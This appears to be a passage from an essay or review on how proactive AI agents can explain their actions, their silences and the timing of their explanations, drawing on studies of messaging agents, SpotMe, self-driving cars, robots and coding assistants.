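Participants made up their own explanations when they had none. One noticed an icon on the phone whenever they took a picture, concluded that the agent was using the camera, and worried about what was happening to photographs of their children. Android shows that icon whenever any app uses the camera. Another knew that the agent measured noise through the microphone and inferred that it measured light through the camera. A third correctly guessed that it used the phone's light sensor.

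Two participants believed that the agent analysed the content of messages. One got the idea from advertisements that follow web searches. The other saw that the agent had not replied to photographs from a boyfriend on a hike, and wanted to be able to change how it handled such messages. A third participant thought that the agent worked through contacts in some order, and suggested that it ask whether to reply to every contact, every third or every fifth. Both proposals were for controls over processes that did not exist.

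The agent's statements about light levels were true, yet people still formed a mistaken belief about the camera, so even a truthful local explanation can mislead people about the rest of the system. Jain and colleagues recommend explaining the mechanism early in a person's use of the agent, including how it detects a new conversation and samples its sensors. A sentence saying that the agent uses the light sensor and never opens the camera or processes messages would have prevented most of the errors.

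Participants corrected some guesses by observation. One asked a partner to send a message during working hours from an unfamiliar location, and the agent replied that its owner was usually busy at that time of day. Another received no replies when messages came in at a dance studio and at work, and concluded that location had little influence. That may have been true of this person's model that week, but the models differed between people and changed daily, so participants could not learn from such experiments how the agent worked in general. Sharing experiences in pairs helped, for example when one participant told another that opening a message stopped the reply, but it also exposed differences that neither could explain.

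People who use agents for software work learn about them in much the same way. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73.9% of respondents said they manually review an agent's changes, 67.0% check its reasoning trace or logs, and 39.1% use another tool or agent to check. According to the paper, reviewing what an agent did does not mean that someone can anticipate what it will do next. Developers can at least review the changed code, whereas users of the messaging agent had no comparable record of the replies it had considered but not sent.

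### From guessing to teaching

The researchers coded the conversations for four kinds of talk: speculating about the agent, learning how it worked, wanting an explanation, and wanting to teach it by setting rules or giving feedback. They then counted how often one kind led to another.

| Step in the discussion | Pairs in which it occurred | Total occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| From speculating to learning | 6 | 23 |
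| From speculating to wanting an explanation | 5 | 16 |
| From speculating to wanting to teach | 4 | 6 |
| From learning to wanting to teach | 4 | 7 |
| From wanting an explanation to wanting to teach | 5 | 16 |

Discussions always began with speculation and ended with teaching. Participants moved on to teaching 29 times, 16 of them right after asking for an explanation. Someone would notice something odd, guess at the cause, ask for an explanation, and then propose a change. One participant agreed that knowing why was helpful, but wanted to know "how do I make it stop doing that?"

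The counts show the order in which topics came up in conversation, not whether one caused another. A talkative pair could contribute many of the 16, and people asked to design an interface are likely to end up proposing features. Still, nobody had told them to design ways of teaching the agent, and all seven pairs discussed situations in which they would rather set a fixed behaviour than rely on a prediction, such as while they sleep. Six pairs also wanted different behaviour for different kinds of contact.

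Some of the designs combined explanation with correction. One pair sketched a list of explanations in which selecting an entry brought up actions for that reply, such as blocking the contact or rewording future messages. Another pair proposed a thumbs-down button, followed by a question about what the agent should have said. For such a design, the explanation must be specific enough for users to correct. Ruth can reject the conclusion that she "seemed busy", but she has nothing specific to correct unless she learns that the agent relied on her calendar entry. Then she can tell it that the entry is only a reminder.

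### The owner knows the real reason

The messaging agent estimated whether its users were available and offered a reason. Unlike most users of AI systems, they already knew the correct answer and the reason for it. Jain and colleagues describe them as having the "ground truth", while the model had only correlations between sensor readings and past behaviour.

One participant's agent had been replying while the participant was actively using the phone. The participant guessed that it had learned to do this from texts left unanswered at such times, but the participant had ignored those texts because they were spam or requests for political donations. If the guess was right, the model had found a real pattern but could not have found the reason for it, because it had no access to what the messages said.

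In the field study, the agent told one participant's father that she was in a noisy environment. She was asleep in bed, and her phone had probably picked up the air conditioner. The noise reading may have been accurate and may well have influenced the model's prediction, but noise wasn't the reason she wasn't answering. Her father couldn't check the explanation and might have thought she was at a party.

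A sentence such as "Ruth may not be available because she is in a noisy place" therefore mixes two claims. The first is that noise raised the model's estimate that Ruth would not attend to the message, and the second is that noise keeps her from answering. SHAP can support only the first, because it measures influences on the prediction, not on Ruth's behavior. An explanation addressed to her should keep to that claim, for instance by saying that the agent expected no answer because she has seldom attended to messages in noisy places. She can then accept that this describes the model correctly and still tell the agent that it has misread her.

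This also limits how far the findings apply to other proactive agents. Users of the messaging agent seldom needed evidence about the outside world, so they had little reason to ask for it. People who use agents that monitor email, prices or software may well ask for it more often. For example, when Ruth's calendar assistant moves a meeting because of a late flight, she can correct its guess about her wishes herself, but she needs the airline's email to check the flight.

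### Do other people ask the same questions?

In 2009, Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied what explanations users wanted from context-aware applications. Several explanation tools of that period could answer only what a system did, what inputs it used, why it acted and why it did not do something else. Lim and Dey found that users ask a wider range of questions, and they later built a toolkit that generates eight types of explanation. The participants who wanted to know how long to leave their phones alone were asking a question outside the four types that the older tools could answer.

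A larger and more recent collection of user questions complicates the focus on "why". In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos of household robots at work and written reports of what a robot had done while its user was out. For each scenario, participants wrote four questions they would want the robot to be able to answer and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. After exclusions, the researchers sorted the remaining 1,893 questions into 12 categories.

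Participants asked most often about the details of what the robot did (21.4% of questions). "Why" questions made up 9.8% and had the second-lowest importance rating, 3.58. Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, were rarer (6.1%) but were rated most important, at 4.01. An agent that can only give reasons for its past actions would therefore leave many questions unanswered, including the ones these participants considered most important.

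But the "why" category is narrower than it sounds, because the researchers separately counted questions about how the robot knew something (6.4%) and how it decided something (5.4%). Someone who asks how the robot knew the right time to feed the cat is asking about its grounds for acting, much as Ruth is when she asks why her assistant acted at noon. Together, the three categories account for 21.6% of the questions, about the same share as questions about the details of what happened. The importance ratings span a small range, with no category averaging below 3.5. One of the "why" questions closely concerns the choice between acting and asking: "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?"

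The written reports are the closest match to proactive action, because the user had not seen the work happen. Of the questions participants asked about the reports, 36% concerned details of what the robot had done, compared with 16% for the videos. This fits the idea that people who return to finished work need to learn what changed before they can ask why. However, the reports were also much less detailed than the videos, and Wachowiak and colleagues attribute the difference to this. Participants were also imagining a robot they did not own, and had to supply four questions whether or not anything puzzled them. The study did not systematically compare chores the user had requested with chores the robot had started by itself.

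Unexpected behaviour prompted much of the curiosity in the messaging study, and newer evidence also links surprise to wanting an explanation. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) gave 33 students and academics written scenarios in which a kitchen robot did something unexpected. Participants rated their surprise on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

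They also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action scored highest, at 4.38 out of 5. Adding a redundant action lowered the rating to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88. Stating only the robot's overall goal scored 1.59. This seems to conflict with the finding of Gyevnar and colleagues that people value explanations of purpose, but the goal probably scored low because users already knew it. In the paper's opening example, a user asks the robot to load cups into the dishwasher and is puzzled when it goes to open the dishwasher first. Repeating that it is loading the cups would add nothing, whereas saying that it can't open the door with its hands full would explain the action. When nobody has requested the action, the user may not know the goal, so the low score should not discourage designers of proactive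 agents from including it in explanations.

The robot chose to detour to the dishwasher without being asked, and agents make many such choices during long assignments. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who give agents long assignments, sometimes lasting 19 hours or more. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. The paper describes an imagined run in which an agent narrows six families of AI models to two and adopts a scoring rule that discards partly correct answers. The researcher asked for the investigation but not for either decision, and may not know there is anything to ask about, so Suh and colleagues consider follow-up questions to the agent only a partial solution.

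So users of reactive agents can also ask, "What did you decide, and why?" The messaging study had no reactive version for comparison, so it cannot show which questions arose because the agent acted unasked. A test could use the same agent with two groups of owners. In the first group, owners would tap a button to have the agent excuse them and let it choose the reason. In the second, it would reply on its own initiative. Both groups would probably ask why it had mentioned the dark room. If only the second group asked why it had replied at all, that question could be attributed to the lack of a request.

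## How can an agent explain that it did nothing?

Some users of the messaging agent wanted to know why it had not sent a reply. Users of a reactive system rarely need to ask this. When Ruth gives her assistant an instruction, she waits for the result and notices if it doesn't come. If she gives no instructions all morning, she expects nothing, so the assistant's inaction needs no explanation. Once she expects it to act unasked, its inaction can need explaining even when she has given no instructions.

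*Omissions and expectations* (2018), a philosophy paper based on four experiments, illustrates the role of expectation with Pierre, a friend who agrees to meet you at a café but doesn't come. Countless other people don't come either, but speakers of languages such as German and Polish regard only Pierre's absence as an omission, and anyone else's as "just a mere nothing". Suppose Ruth's flight is late and her assistant doesn't move Thursday's meeting. If it moved a meeting last month when her train was cancelled, she will probably expect it to do so again and want to know why it didn't. A new user who thinks the assistant only follows requests wouldn't find its inaction odd.

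Ruth can't tell from her calendar what went wrong, or whether anything did. The meeting looks the same in all the cases below, but the cases call for different responses.

| Why the meeting did not move | What Ruth could do |
|---|---|
| The assistant had stopped running | Restart it and check what else it missed |
| The airline's email went to an inbox it cannot access | Connect that inbox |
| It was still waiting for Omar's calendar to load | Wait, or move the meeting herself |
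| It processed the email but detected no clash | Correct the meeting's time or place |
| It detected the clash but estimated that she would rather phone in | Tell it that she wants to attend in person |
| It would have moved the meeting, but her settings forbade it | Change the setting or keep it |

An action usually produces something, such as a message or a new calendar entry, that the agent can attach an explanation to. When the agent does nothing, there is no such item, so Ruth may not know there is anything to ask about.

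### When silence is a fault

Hospital alerts are much simpler than AI agents, but they also reach doctors without being requested, and they show how long a fault can be mistaken for a decision not to act. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. Existing patients' records kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them and its overall frequency fell only gradually.

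One of the investigators discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. By then it had fired 23,519 times, when it should have fired an estimated 33,293 times. The team then plotted the history of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days.

Users noticed extra alerts much more easily than missing ones. When a software upgrade caused a flood of mistaken reminders, including one to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, many users reported it immediately. When an alert was missing, they had nothing to report, because a doctor could reasonably assume that the patient didn't need the test. The lead alert's failure became obvious only when the team looked at how often it had appeared over several years.

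### Explaining why not

A "why not" explanation gives the reason a system did not take an action. When the action depends on explicit conditions, the explanation can identify the one that was not met. For example, *ProACT* (2026) describes an agent for group conversations that decides at every turn whether to message the group. It should speak only if the conversation shows a breakdown in collaboration, its message would address that breakdown, and the message is likely to help without disrupting productive discussion. If the group was already clearing up its own misunderstanding, that alone explains the agent's silence.

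But naming only one failed condition can mislead if another has failed too. The lead alert stopped because someone had apparently added two conditions to it by accident, one about the child's gender and one about smoking. Neither specified a value to match, so neither could ever be true. If an engineer had learned only about the smoking condition and removed it, the alert would still not have fired. Likewise, if Ruth's assistant says only that her inbox is disconnected, she will expect it to act once she connects the inbox, even if her settings also forbid it to move meetings. A useful explanation has to cover everything that would need to change for the assistant to act.

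"Why not" explanations may also teach people less than "why" explanations. In 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with various automatically generated explanations, then tested their understanding. Explanations of why the system behaved as it did led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it did not behave in some other way led to poorer understanding, though people still performed adequately. This is a reason to prefer "why" explanations when a system has done something, but when an agent has done nothing, its user has no action to ask "why" about.

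The agent also needs a good reason for doing nothing before it can explain that reason. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, requires "investigated non-action": an agent that should leave something alone must first gather the evidence that establishes why, and then stop. Suppose Ruth's assistant doesn't move the Thursday meeting because it has found a note that she will phone in. Her calendar would look the same if the assistant had never checked, but then it would have had no reason to leave the meeting alone. A good explanation would therefore include what it checked: "Your flight is late, but your notes say you'll phone in, so I didn't move Thursday's meeting."

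### SpotMe, an assistant with a record of its silences

In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign built SpotMe, a proactive assistant that lets users look up its decisions to stay silent. They first studied 14 people exploring a public dashboard of interactive charts about fatal uses of force by US police. Participants thought an AI assistant was following along and sending them messages, but the messages came from a researcher who could see their screens and hear them think aloud.

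Participants responded positively to 38 of the researcher's 70 unrequested interventions. The others were often badly timed or unwelcome. One person read a label and said "whatever that means", but declined the researcher's offer to explain it. In interviews, participants said they wanted to know what the assistant had attended to and why it had stepped in, and to have some control over what it observed and when it helped.

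SpotMe automates the researcher's role. Every 15 seconds, this browser extension sends an AI model the last 30 seconds of activity: ten screenshots, a transcript of the user's speech, and a log of mouse and keyboard use. If the user has asked SpotMe a question, the model answers it. Otherwise, the model summarizes what the user seems to be doing and looks for one useful contribution, such as correcting a misread number. If the model finds none, SpotMe stays silent.

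If there is something useful to contribute, the model assesses how strong the evidence is, how much the user would benefit, what would happen if SpotMe stayed silent, and what harm mistaken or unwanted help could do. The last three correspond roughly to terms in Horvitz's rule, but the model describes them in words instead of calculating utilities. It then chooses Silence, Ask or Assist. SpotMe asks when a brief question could resolve an important uncertainty, and assists when it already has enough information. In the paper's example, a user named Mikayl says that 70% of the incidents involved Black people, while the chart shows 35%. SpotMe corrects him without asking because the evidence is strong and silence could leave the mistake uncorrected.

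The software then applies the user's settings, and records both what the model would have done and what the settings allowed. Later in the example, Mikayl has switched off help with interpreting data and mentions rumours he has heard about a county. SpotMe would have offered a more cautious reading of the county's figures, but the setting keeps it silent. From this record, Mikayl can tell that his own setting was responsible and that the model had not missed the opportunity.

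Users can see these records in an audit panel. Each entry shows what SpotMe picked up from the screen, speech and clicks, what it inferred the user was doing, what help it considered, and how it weighed acting against staying silent. If SpotMe withheld help, the entry shows whether the reason was weak evidence, little expected benefit, the drawbacks of acting or the user's settings.

### How people read the silences

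Sixteen people then tried SpotMe on the same dashboard, in sessions of about 90 minutes. They used it for five to ten minutes before the researchers introduced the audit panel. Looking back on those first minutes, one participant recalled thinking a silence was a delay and wondering "why is it taking so long?" Another had thought SpotMe might be lagging or waiting for a direct question. A third had assumed it was "just kind of waiting to intervene", but after using the panel, they described its silence as a "calculated decision".

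Delay was a reasonable guess, because SpotMe took 13.2 seconds on average to reach a decision. When a decision took longer than 15 seconds, SpotMe skipped an evaluation to avoid giving help too late. Some silences may therefore have been periods when it made no decision, and the panel would have no reasons to show for them.

All 16 participants agreed that seeing SpotMe's silent decisions helped them understand how it was deciding, with an average rating of 6.44 out of 7. They rated its explanations for intervening about equally helpful, at 6.50. But these ratings measure only how well participants thought they understood SpotMe. The study had no comparison group without the panel, and it did not test whether participants could predict when SpotMe would stay silent.

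Participants who understood why SpotMe had stayed silent didn't always agree with it. Five disagreed with a decision or with part of the reasoning behind it. One understood that SpotMe had stayed silent because they had found the right part of the dashboard, but would still have liked confirmation. Another told it, "Don't stay silent next time". A third had also wanted confirmation, but after reading the explanation decided that not being "spoon fed" was a good thing. Explaining inaction can thus help people by showing them that the agent was right to hold back or by giving them something specific to object to.

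Five participants could see what SpotMe had sensed but not how it drew conclusions about them from that data. One participant, on learning that SpotMe had treated their behaviour as a sign of confusion, asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" and wondered whether it had timed their clicks or tracked how calmly the cursor moved. Users of the messaging agent had a similar question about its replies. The problem is harder when an agent stays silent, because a user who disagrees with a reply can at least point to what was wrong with it.

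The panel also gave people ideas about how to get SpotMe's attention. One participant deliberately highlighted text because they knew SpotMe tracked clicks, and another started asking leading questions. Three more expected to make an extra effort if they switched off one of its information sources. One of them said that with the microphone off, they would have to be more deliberate about clicking and scrolling, which sounded "a little bit ... tiring". Khan and colleagues use the term "legibility work" for the effort people put into making their activity easier for an AI system to interpret. Only five of the 16 participants described it, and the study required everyone to think aloud. Still, this effort is a drawback, because people exploring data also click and talk to work things out for themselves.

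### Watching without taking part

At the end of the session, participants chose the settings they would want if SpotMe were installed on their own computers. They could switch off its access to the screen, speech, or mouse and keyboard, and separately choose what it could do unasked. Under the Assist setting, it could help directly, ask first or stay silent. Under Ask, it could ask or stay silent, and under Silence, it could never intervene unasked.

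Seven participants chose Assist, four chose Ask and two chose Silence. The other three said it depended on the situation. Those who chose Assist didn't necessarily want constant help. One found it less tedious to ignore unwanted suggestions than to keep being asked whether they wanted any. Those who chose Ask mostly wanted time to think for themselves first.

Nine participants left all three sources of information on, and four of them chose Ask or Silence. One wanted SpotMe to keep "observing, digesting, processing everything" without speaking, so that it would already have the context when asked for help. This participant also wanted SpotMe to speak up about serious misreadings of the data, which the Silence setting did not allow. Another, who had chosen Ask, would switch to Silence when working with teammates but leave the sensing on so they could later review what SpotMe had considered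 saying.

A user couldn't set these preferences with a single control for how proactive the assistant should be. Turning it down to avoid interruptions might also stop the assistant from following the work, and turning it up to give the assistant more context might lead to more interruptions. Ruth might likewise want her assistant to monitor her travel emails but never change her calendar.

Separate controls for what an assistant follows and when it speaks make explanations of inaction more important, because an assistant that is following everything but forbidden to speak looks the same as one that has stopped working or stopped collecting information. One participant wanted SpotMe to filter out a personal conversation if their husband came into the room, and another wanted an indicator for when it treated something they had said as important. Both were concerned about what a silent assistant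 was taking in, which it would not address by explaining only why it did or didn't help.

Participants made these choices at the end of one session on a researcher's computer, and all of them had started with every source turned on and the assistant set to Assist. The choices show that people can want broad sensing with little intervention, but not how common this preference would be among people who use such an assistant long term.

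### Which silences should an agent show?

SpotMe can make a decision every 15 seconds, or 240 an hour, and most of them are to do nothing. A full list would be too long for anyone to read, so the audit panel includes only some of its decisions to do nothing and doesn't repeat an entry while the situation stays the same. Khan and colleagues did not compare different ways of selecting which ones to include.

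OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, largely lets users decide how they learn that it did nothing. By default, it wakes every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, it produces a standard all-clear message, which the software hides. Users can choose to receive these messages, up to 48 a day, or rely on a status indicator instead.

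Even someone who received every all-clear would sometimes get no message and not know why. OpenClaw skips a check if, for example, the agent is busy or the time falls outside the hours its user has set. Unless the user has specified where messages should go, it runs the check but sends nothing to any outside app, whatever it finds. An hour without a message could therefore mean that two checks found nothing, that no check took place, or that OpenClaw found a problem and had nowhere to send the warning.

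One option is to show the inactions that a user is most likely to regard as omissions. If Ruth's assistant has moved meetings for late flights before, it should record why it didn't move this one. The same applies when she has set something up expecting the agent to act on it, like the messaging-agent user who labelled a workplace and then received no replies there. The assistant should also record when a setting caused it to do nothing, because she may have forgotten the setting or not foreseen its effect.

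Close decisions are also worth showing, because a small correction from the user could change what the agent does next time. Using the earlier values for Ruth's meeting, if there is a 40% probability that she wants it moved, doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.76 and asking has 0.74. At 5%, doing nothing has 0.97 and asking has about 0.71, so she has much more reason to review the first decision.

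The assistant should keep most of these explanations in a record and show them only when she looks for them, because notifying her that it had decided not to interrupt would itself interrupt her. Two SpotMe participants imagined using the panel this way to review withheld help, one after studying and the other after a team discussion.

An agent that has stopped running can't report that it has stopped, but the software around it can display when it last completed a check. Ruth can then at least tell whether the agent had nothing to do or crashed. This would not have exposed the fault in the amiodarone alert, which was running normally with an outdated drug code. To catch that kind of fault, the software would also have to compare how often the agent acts with how often it used to, and notify Ruth if, for example, the agent had moved no meetings since her airline changed its email format.

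## Should the explanation come before, during or after the action?

An agent that does nothing can usually leave its explanation in a record where the user can find it. Timing matters more when the agent acts, because Ruth can't stop a new invitation to Omar once her assistant has sent it.

Airline pilots met this problem decades ago. In 1997, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described "automation surprises", in which an aircraft's automation does something its crew did not expect. For example, an autopilot may change from climbing to levelling off as the aircraft nears an altitude the crew entered earlier, without anyone giving a command at that moment. Earl Wiener, who studied the crews of highly automated airliners, had already reported that pilots often asked what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking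 Now*, credit the 1997 work with showing that explanations help avoid such surprises and the bad feelings that come with them.

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory sorted the information that would answer such questions into three levels of transparency. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and trying to achieve, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is. If Ruth's assistant is about to move her meeting with Omar, level 1 is that it is moving the meeting to Friday at ten. Level 2 is that her flight lands too late on Thursday and that both are free on Friday. Level 3 is that Omar will probably accept, but Ruth will lose the meeting room.

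The levels describe what an explanation contains, but its timing affects how useful each level is. Level 3 is most useful to Ruth before the action, when she can still decide to keep the room and phone in instead. Afterwards, the assistant can replace its forecast with the result, which is that Omar has accepted and someone else has the room.

### What each moment allows

A preview describes what the agent is about to do and why, which lets the user refuse. A running account describes the work as it happens and lets the user interrupt. An account given afterward lets the user repair any damage and learn what to expect next time.

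Suppose the airline cancels Ruth's flight and her assistant starts rearranging her six Thursday meetings. With a preview, she could tell it to leave the client's meeting alone. With a running account, she might stop it after two changes, when she sees that it is moving everything to Friday morning. With an account that evening, she could restore the client's meeting and tell the assistant never to move a client meeting again. A running account is no use for a single calendar change, which takes less than a second.

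When the assistant should explain itself depends on whether it has Ruth's attention. If she had asked it to clear her Thursday, she would probably be looking at the screen when it replied. When it starts unasked, she may be giving a presentation or be asleep, so it has to get her attention or act without it. If it sends a message saying it will move the meetings in ten minutes, she can veto the change only if she reads the message before then.

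*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this loss of attention. In the study, 18 computer science students wrote three small Python programs, each with a different version of an AI assistant. One version responded only to requests. Another also sent messages and edited code unasked, for example after the student ran the program or had been idle for 30 seconds. Students rated their awareness of the assistant's actions at 6.56 out of 7 when it only responded to requests and 4.17 when it also acted unasked. One student found the unasked edits chaotic because nothing showed which part of the code the assistant had changed.

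This study is one of the few that directly compare requested and unrequested help. The two versions used the same model but did not perform identical actions. The result supports the idea that people lose track of actions they did not request, even when sitting in front of the screen.

### Explaining before the action

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) studied explanations of an action the driver had not requested. Sixty-four students drove a simulated car that braked by itself for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker but left the steering to them. Just before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both facts in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

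Drivers who heard only that the car was braking strayed over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Koo and colleagues suspect that hearing about the action alone encouraged drivers to leave too much to the car. Drivers also accepted the system more readily when the message included a reason. Those who heard both the action and the reason drove most safely but also had the most negative feelings, perhaps because they had too much to take in at once. The safety evidence is thin, since only one of six driving measures showed a significant effect. Still, it suggests that a preview should include a reason, which in an emergency may have to be as short as two words.

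All the messages in that experiment came before the car braked. Du and colleagues compared explanations given at different times, using a simulated car that drove itself throughout. Each of 32 people took four rides of six to eight minutes, during which the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing its route. The car gave no explanations on one ride, explained each action seven seconds beforehand on another, and explained it within a second afterwards on another. On the remaining ride, it gave the reason beforehand and then asked for permission.

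People trusted the car most when it explained its actions before taking them. When the researchers averaged the ratings for early and late explanations, they found no significant improvement over no explanation, so they concluded that the explanation has to come before the action. The car that asked for permission received lower trust ratings than the car that only explained in advance, and people judged it less intelligent. When participants ranked the four rides by trust, however, they placed these two about equally. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the rides.

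The events differed from ride to ride, so some of the difference in trust may have come from them rather than from the timing of the explanations. With early explanations, for instance, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle, whereas with late ones it changed lanes to avoid a truck that had stopped abruptly.

The robot study mentioned earlier, *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), has a similar problem. Its 186 participants watched videos of a robot that failed to put a screw into a kit of gearbox parts because the screw bin was empty, someone had moved the bin, or the tray for the kit was out of reach. In one version, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. In a second, it tried, failed, and named the step that had gone wrong. In a third, it kept checking the assumptions behind its plan, such as that it could reach the tray. If one was false,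 it explained the problem before attempting a step that would fail.

The early explanations did best. When the bin was empty, 63% of viewers identified the cause after an early explanation, compared with 38% after a late one and 24% after the bare report of failure. When the tray was out of reach, the figures were 81%, 39% and 33%. Of the 186 participants, 127 preferred the early explanation.

But the early explanations were also more informative. They gave the underlying problem, while the late ones gave only the failed step, though a robot could also say after failing that the bin was empty. Timing and content are hard to separate in the participants' ratings too, because people apparently judged the timing partly by what the robot said. They rated the timing of the late explanation as more appropriate than that of the bare report (4.35 against 3.76 out of 7), although both came at the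 same point in the robot's work.

Explaining first can also worsen people's reactions. In *Explaining Before or After Acting?*, Stange and Kopp (2021) tested a social robot that explained its undesirable behaviour either beforehand or afterwards. People found the behaviour less desirable when the robot explained it in advance, although the researchers had expected the early explanation to help. People who heard the explanation first felt less uncertain about what would happen next, but they also felt less in control, trusted the robot less and were less inclined to have contact with it. These last findings come from exploratory analyses, so they are more tentative than the main result.

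The conflict with Du and colleagues may be due to the action being explained. Their car acted reasonably, so an early explanation prepared people for something they would probably have accepted anyway. Stange and Kopp's robot gave people advance notice of something they did not want. If Ruth reads "I'm about to move your most important client" and cannot object, the preview may only make her feel powerless. Letting her reply "don't" would help her more.

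The best time to explain may also depend on whether the system deserves trust. *When to Explain?* (Chen, Liao and Sundar, 2024) reports an experiment with 303 people that varied when an AI system explained itself and whether its performance was biased. Early explanations seemed most valuable when the system was biased, and late ones when it was not. People who received both tended to feel better able to match their trust to the system, although the repetition was a drawback. Their feeling this way does not show that they trusted the system the right amount. The result is a reason for a proactive agent to explain its known weaknesses before it starts acting, for instance by warning Ruth that it often mistakes tentative bookings for firm ones.

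### Showing the work as it happens

Pu and colleagues also built a version of their programming assistant that made its unasked work visible. The assistant had its own cursor, which moved to the code it was working on, and a bubble beside it showed its status, such as "Writing code...". New code appeared with a purple highlight. This version also let students hold separate conversations about particular lines.

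| Students' average ratings, from 1 to 7 | Requests only | Also acts unasked | Acts unasked, with visible activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the assistant's actions | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Disruption | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |

The averages were better for the proactive version that showed its work, but neither difference from the other proactive version was statistically significant. Even if the improvement is real, the separate conversations may have caused some of it. The interviews give better reasons for showing the work. Students said the cursor showed them where the assistant was focusing, and one said it was clear when the assistant was taking its turn to write. Others found it distracting or thought it took up too much space.

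The cursor and bubble mostly supplied level 1 information. A student could see that the assistant was rewriting a function, but not necessarily why. In Koo and colleagues' study, people drove worst when the message gave only the action, so a running account should probably include a brief reason for each major step. For Ruth's six meetings, "Moving the budget review because Priya is away on Friday" would give her more to object to than "Updating calendar..."

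A running account also doesn't help someone who isn't watching. The purple highlight faded after five seconds, so a student who looked away could miss it. An agent that works overnight needs to save its running account and turn it into a summary, so the user can find the few important steps without replaying the whole night.

### Waiting for a good moment

An agent can also prepare an action and then wait before presenting it. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested this approach with 15 professional developers over five days of their normal work. Their assistant, ProAIDE, offered code improvements when a developer gave the AI an ambiguous instruction, rejected an AI edit, or committed changes (saved a finished set of edits to the project's history).

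Developers opened 52% of the offers made after a commit, 46% of those made after an ambiguous instruction, and 31% of those made after they rejected an edit. They dismissed 62% of the offers in this last group, which one developer compared to advertising. The students in the study by Pu and colleagues also welcomed help at natural breaks, such as after running a program. They were less happy when the assistant took a long pause to mean they were stuck, because they were often thinking.

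ProAIDE also divides its preview into stages. First a small cue appears near the developer's cursor, or in the corner of the screen after a commit. If the developer selects it, a chat panel opens with a title, a short reason and the proposed code. The developer can apply the change only after this panel opens. Kuo and colleagues chose this design after trying an earlier version on seven developers. The developers found it intrusive when the chat opened by itself, and they wanted to inspect edits before the assistant put them into their files. One thought a large change was "too risky to accept all at once", so the team favoured several small ones. *Need Help?*, a 2024 paper, describes another coding assistant that previews how a suggestion would fit into the programmer's existing code. Programmers can also copy the suggestion and adapt it themselves.

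Such a preview works without much attention at first, because ignoring the cue does little harm. But it protects the user only if the agent waits for a response before acting. If ProAIDE had applied its changes whenever a developer ignored the cue, it would have changed code in 31% of the cases that began with an ambiguous instruction.

Well-timed help may also be quicker to deal with. In the ProAIDE study, developers took 45.4 seconds on average to respond to a suggestion when the assistant had started the chat and 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. Pu and colleagues found a similar difference. People spent about 20 seconds on each response from the proactive assistants and 34.5 seconds on each response from the one that only answered requests. Both teams suggest that the proactive help fitted what people were already doing.

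These figures do not show that people understood unrequested help better, because a short reading time can mean either that an explanation is clear or that someone has stopped checking. Developers had already chosen to open ProAIDE's offers, and the questions they asked unprompted may have been harder. Timing also ended when they accepted or copied the code, whether or not they had understood it. Several students in the other study worried that they understood their programs less when the assistant took the initiative.

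Sometimes the agent has to explain an event that is already happening. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car and compared two voice agents. One spoke immediately at every event. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Passengers rated each response from 1 to 7.

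Waiting worked well when the drop-off point was blocked and the passenger was watching a video. The delay reduced the interruption rating from 4.34 to 2.51, and the message remained about as useful. When a pedestrian crossed and the passenger was already watching the road, silence reduced the interruption rating from 3.68 to 1.49, but it also reduced the usefulness rating from 4.71 to 2.39. Some passengers were glad not to hear about something they could see through the windscreen, while others missed the confirmation that the car had detected the pedestrian too. For an approaching emergency vehicle, both agents spoke immediately, and passengers rated this as the most appropriate response.

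Hamid and colleagues chose in advance when the second agent would wait or stay silent. Their results therefore show that a well-chosen delay helps, but not that an agent can choose one by itself. One passenger said a delay was fine as long as the information was "still useful at the later moment".

### Matching the moment to the action

No experiment has compared all these moments for the same unasked action, so the table is an inference from what each moment allows and from the studies of cars, robots and coding tools.

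| Situation | Best time to explain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The action is hard to reverse and can wait | Before, with the action on hold until Ruth responds | Cancelling a meeting with a client |
| The action is easy to reverse | Afterwards, at the next break in Ruth's work | Moving Omar's meeting |
| The work has many steps and Ruth is watching | Before, with the plan, and then during | Rearranging a whole week |
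| The action is urgent and Ruth is present | At once, in a few words, with details later | Changing her route to the airport because of an accident |
| The action is urgent and hard to reverse, and Ruth is away | When she sets the agent up, and again afterwards | Buying the last seat on another flight |

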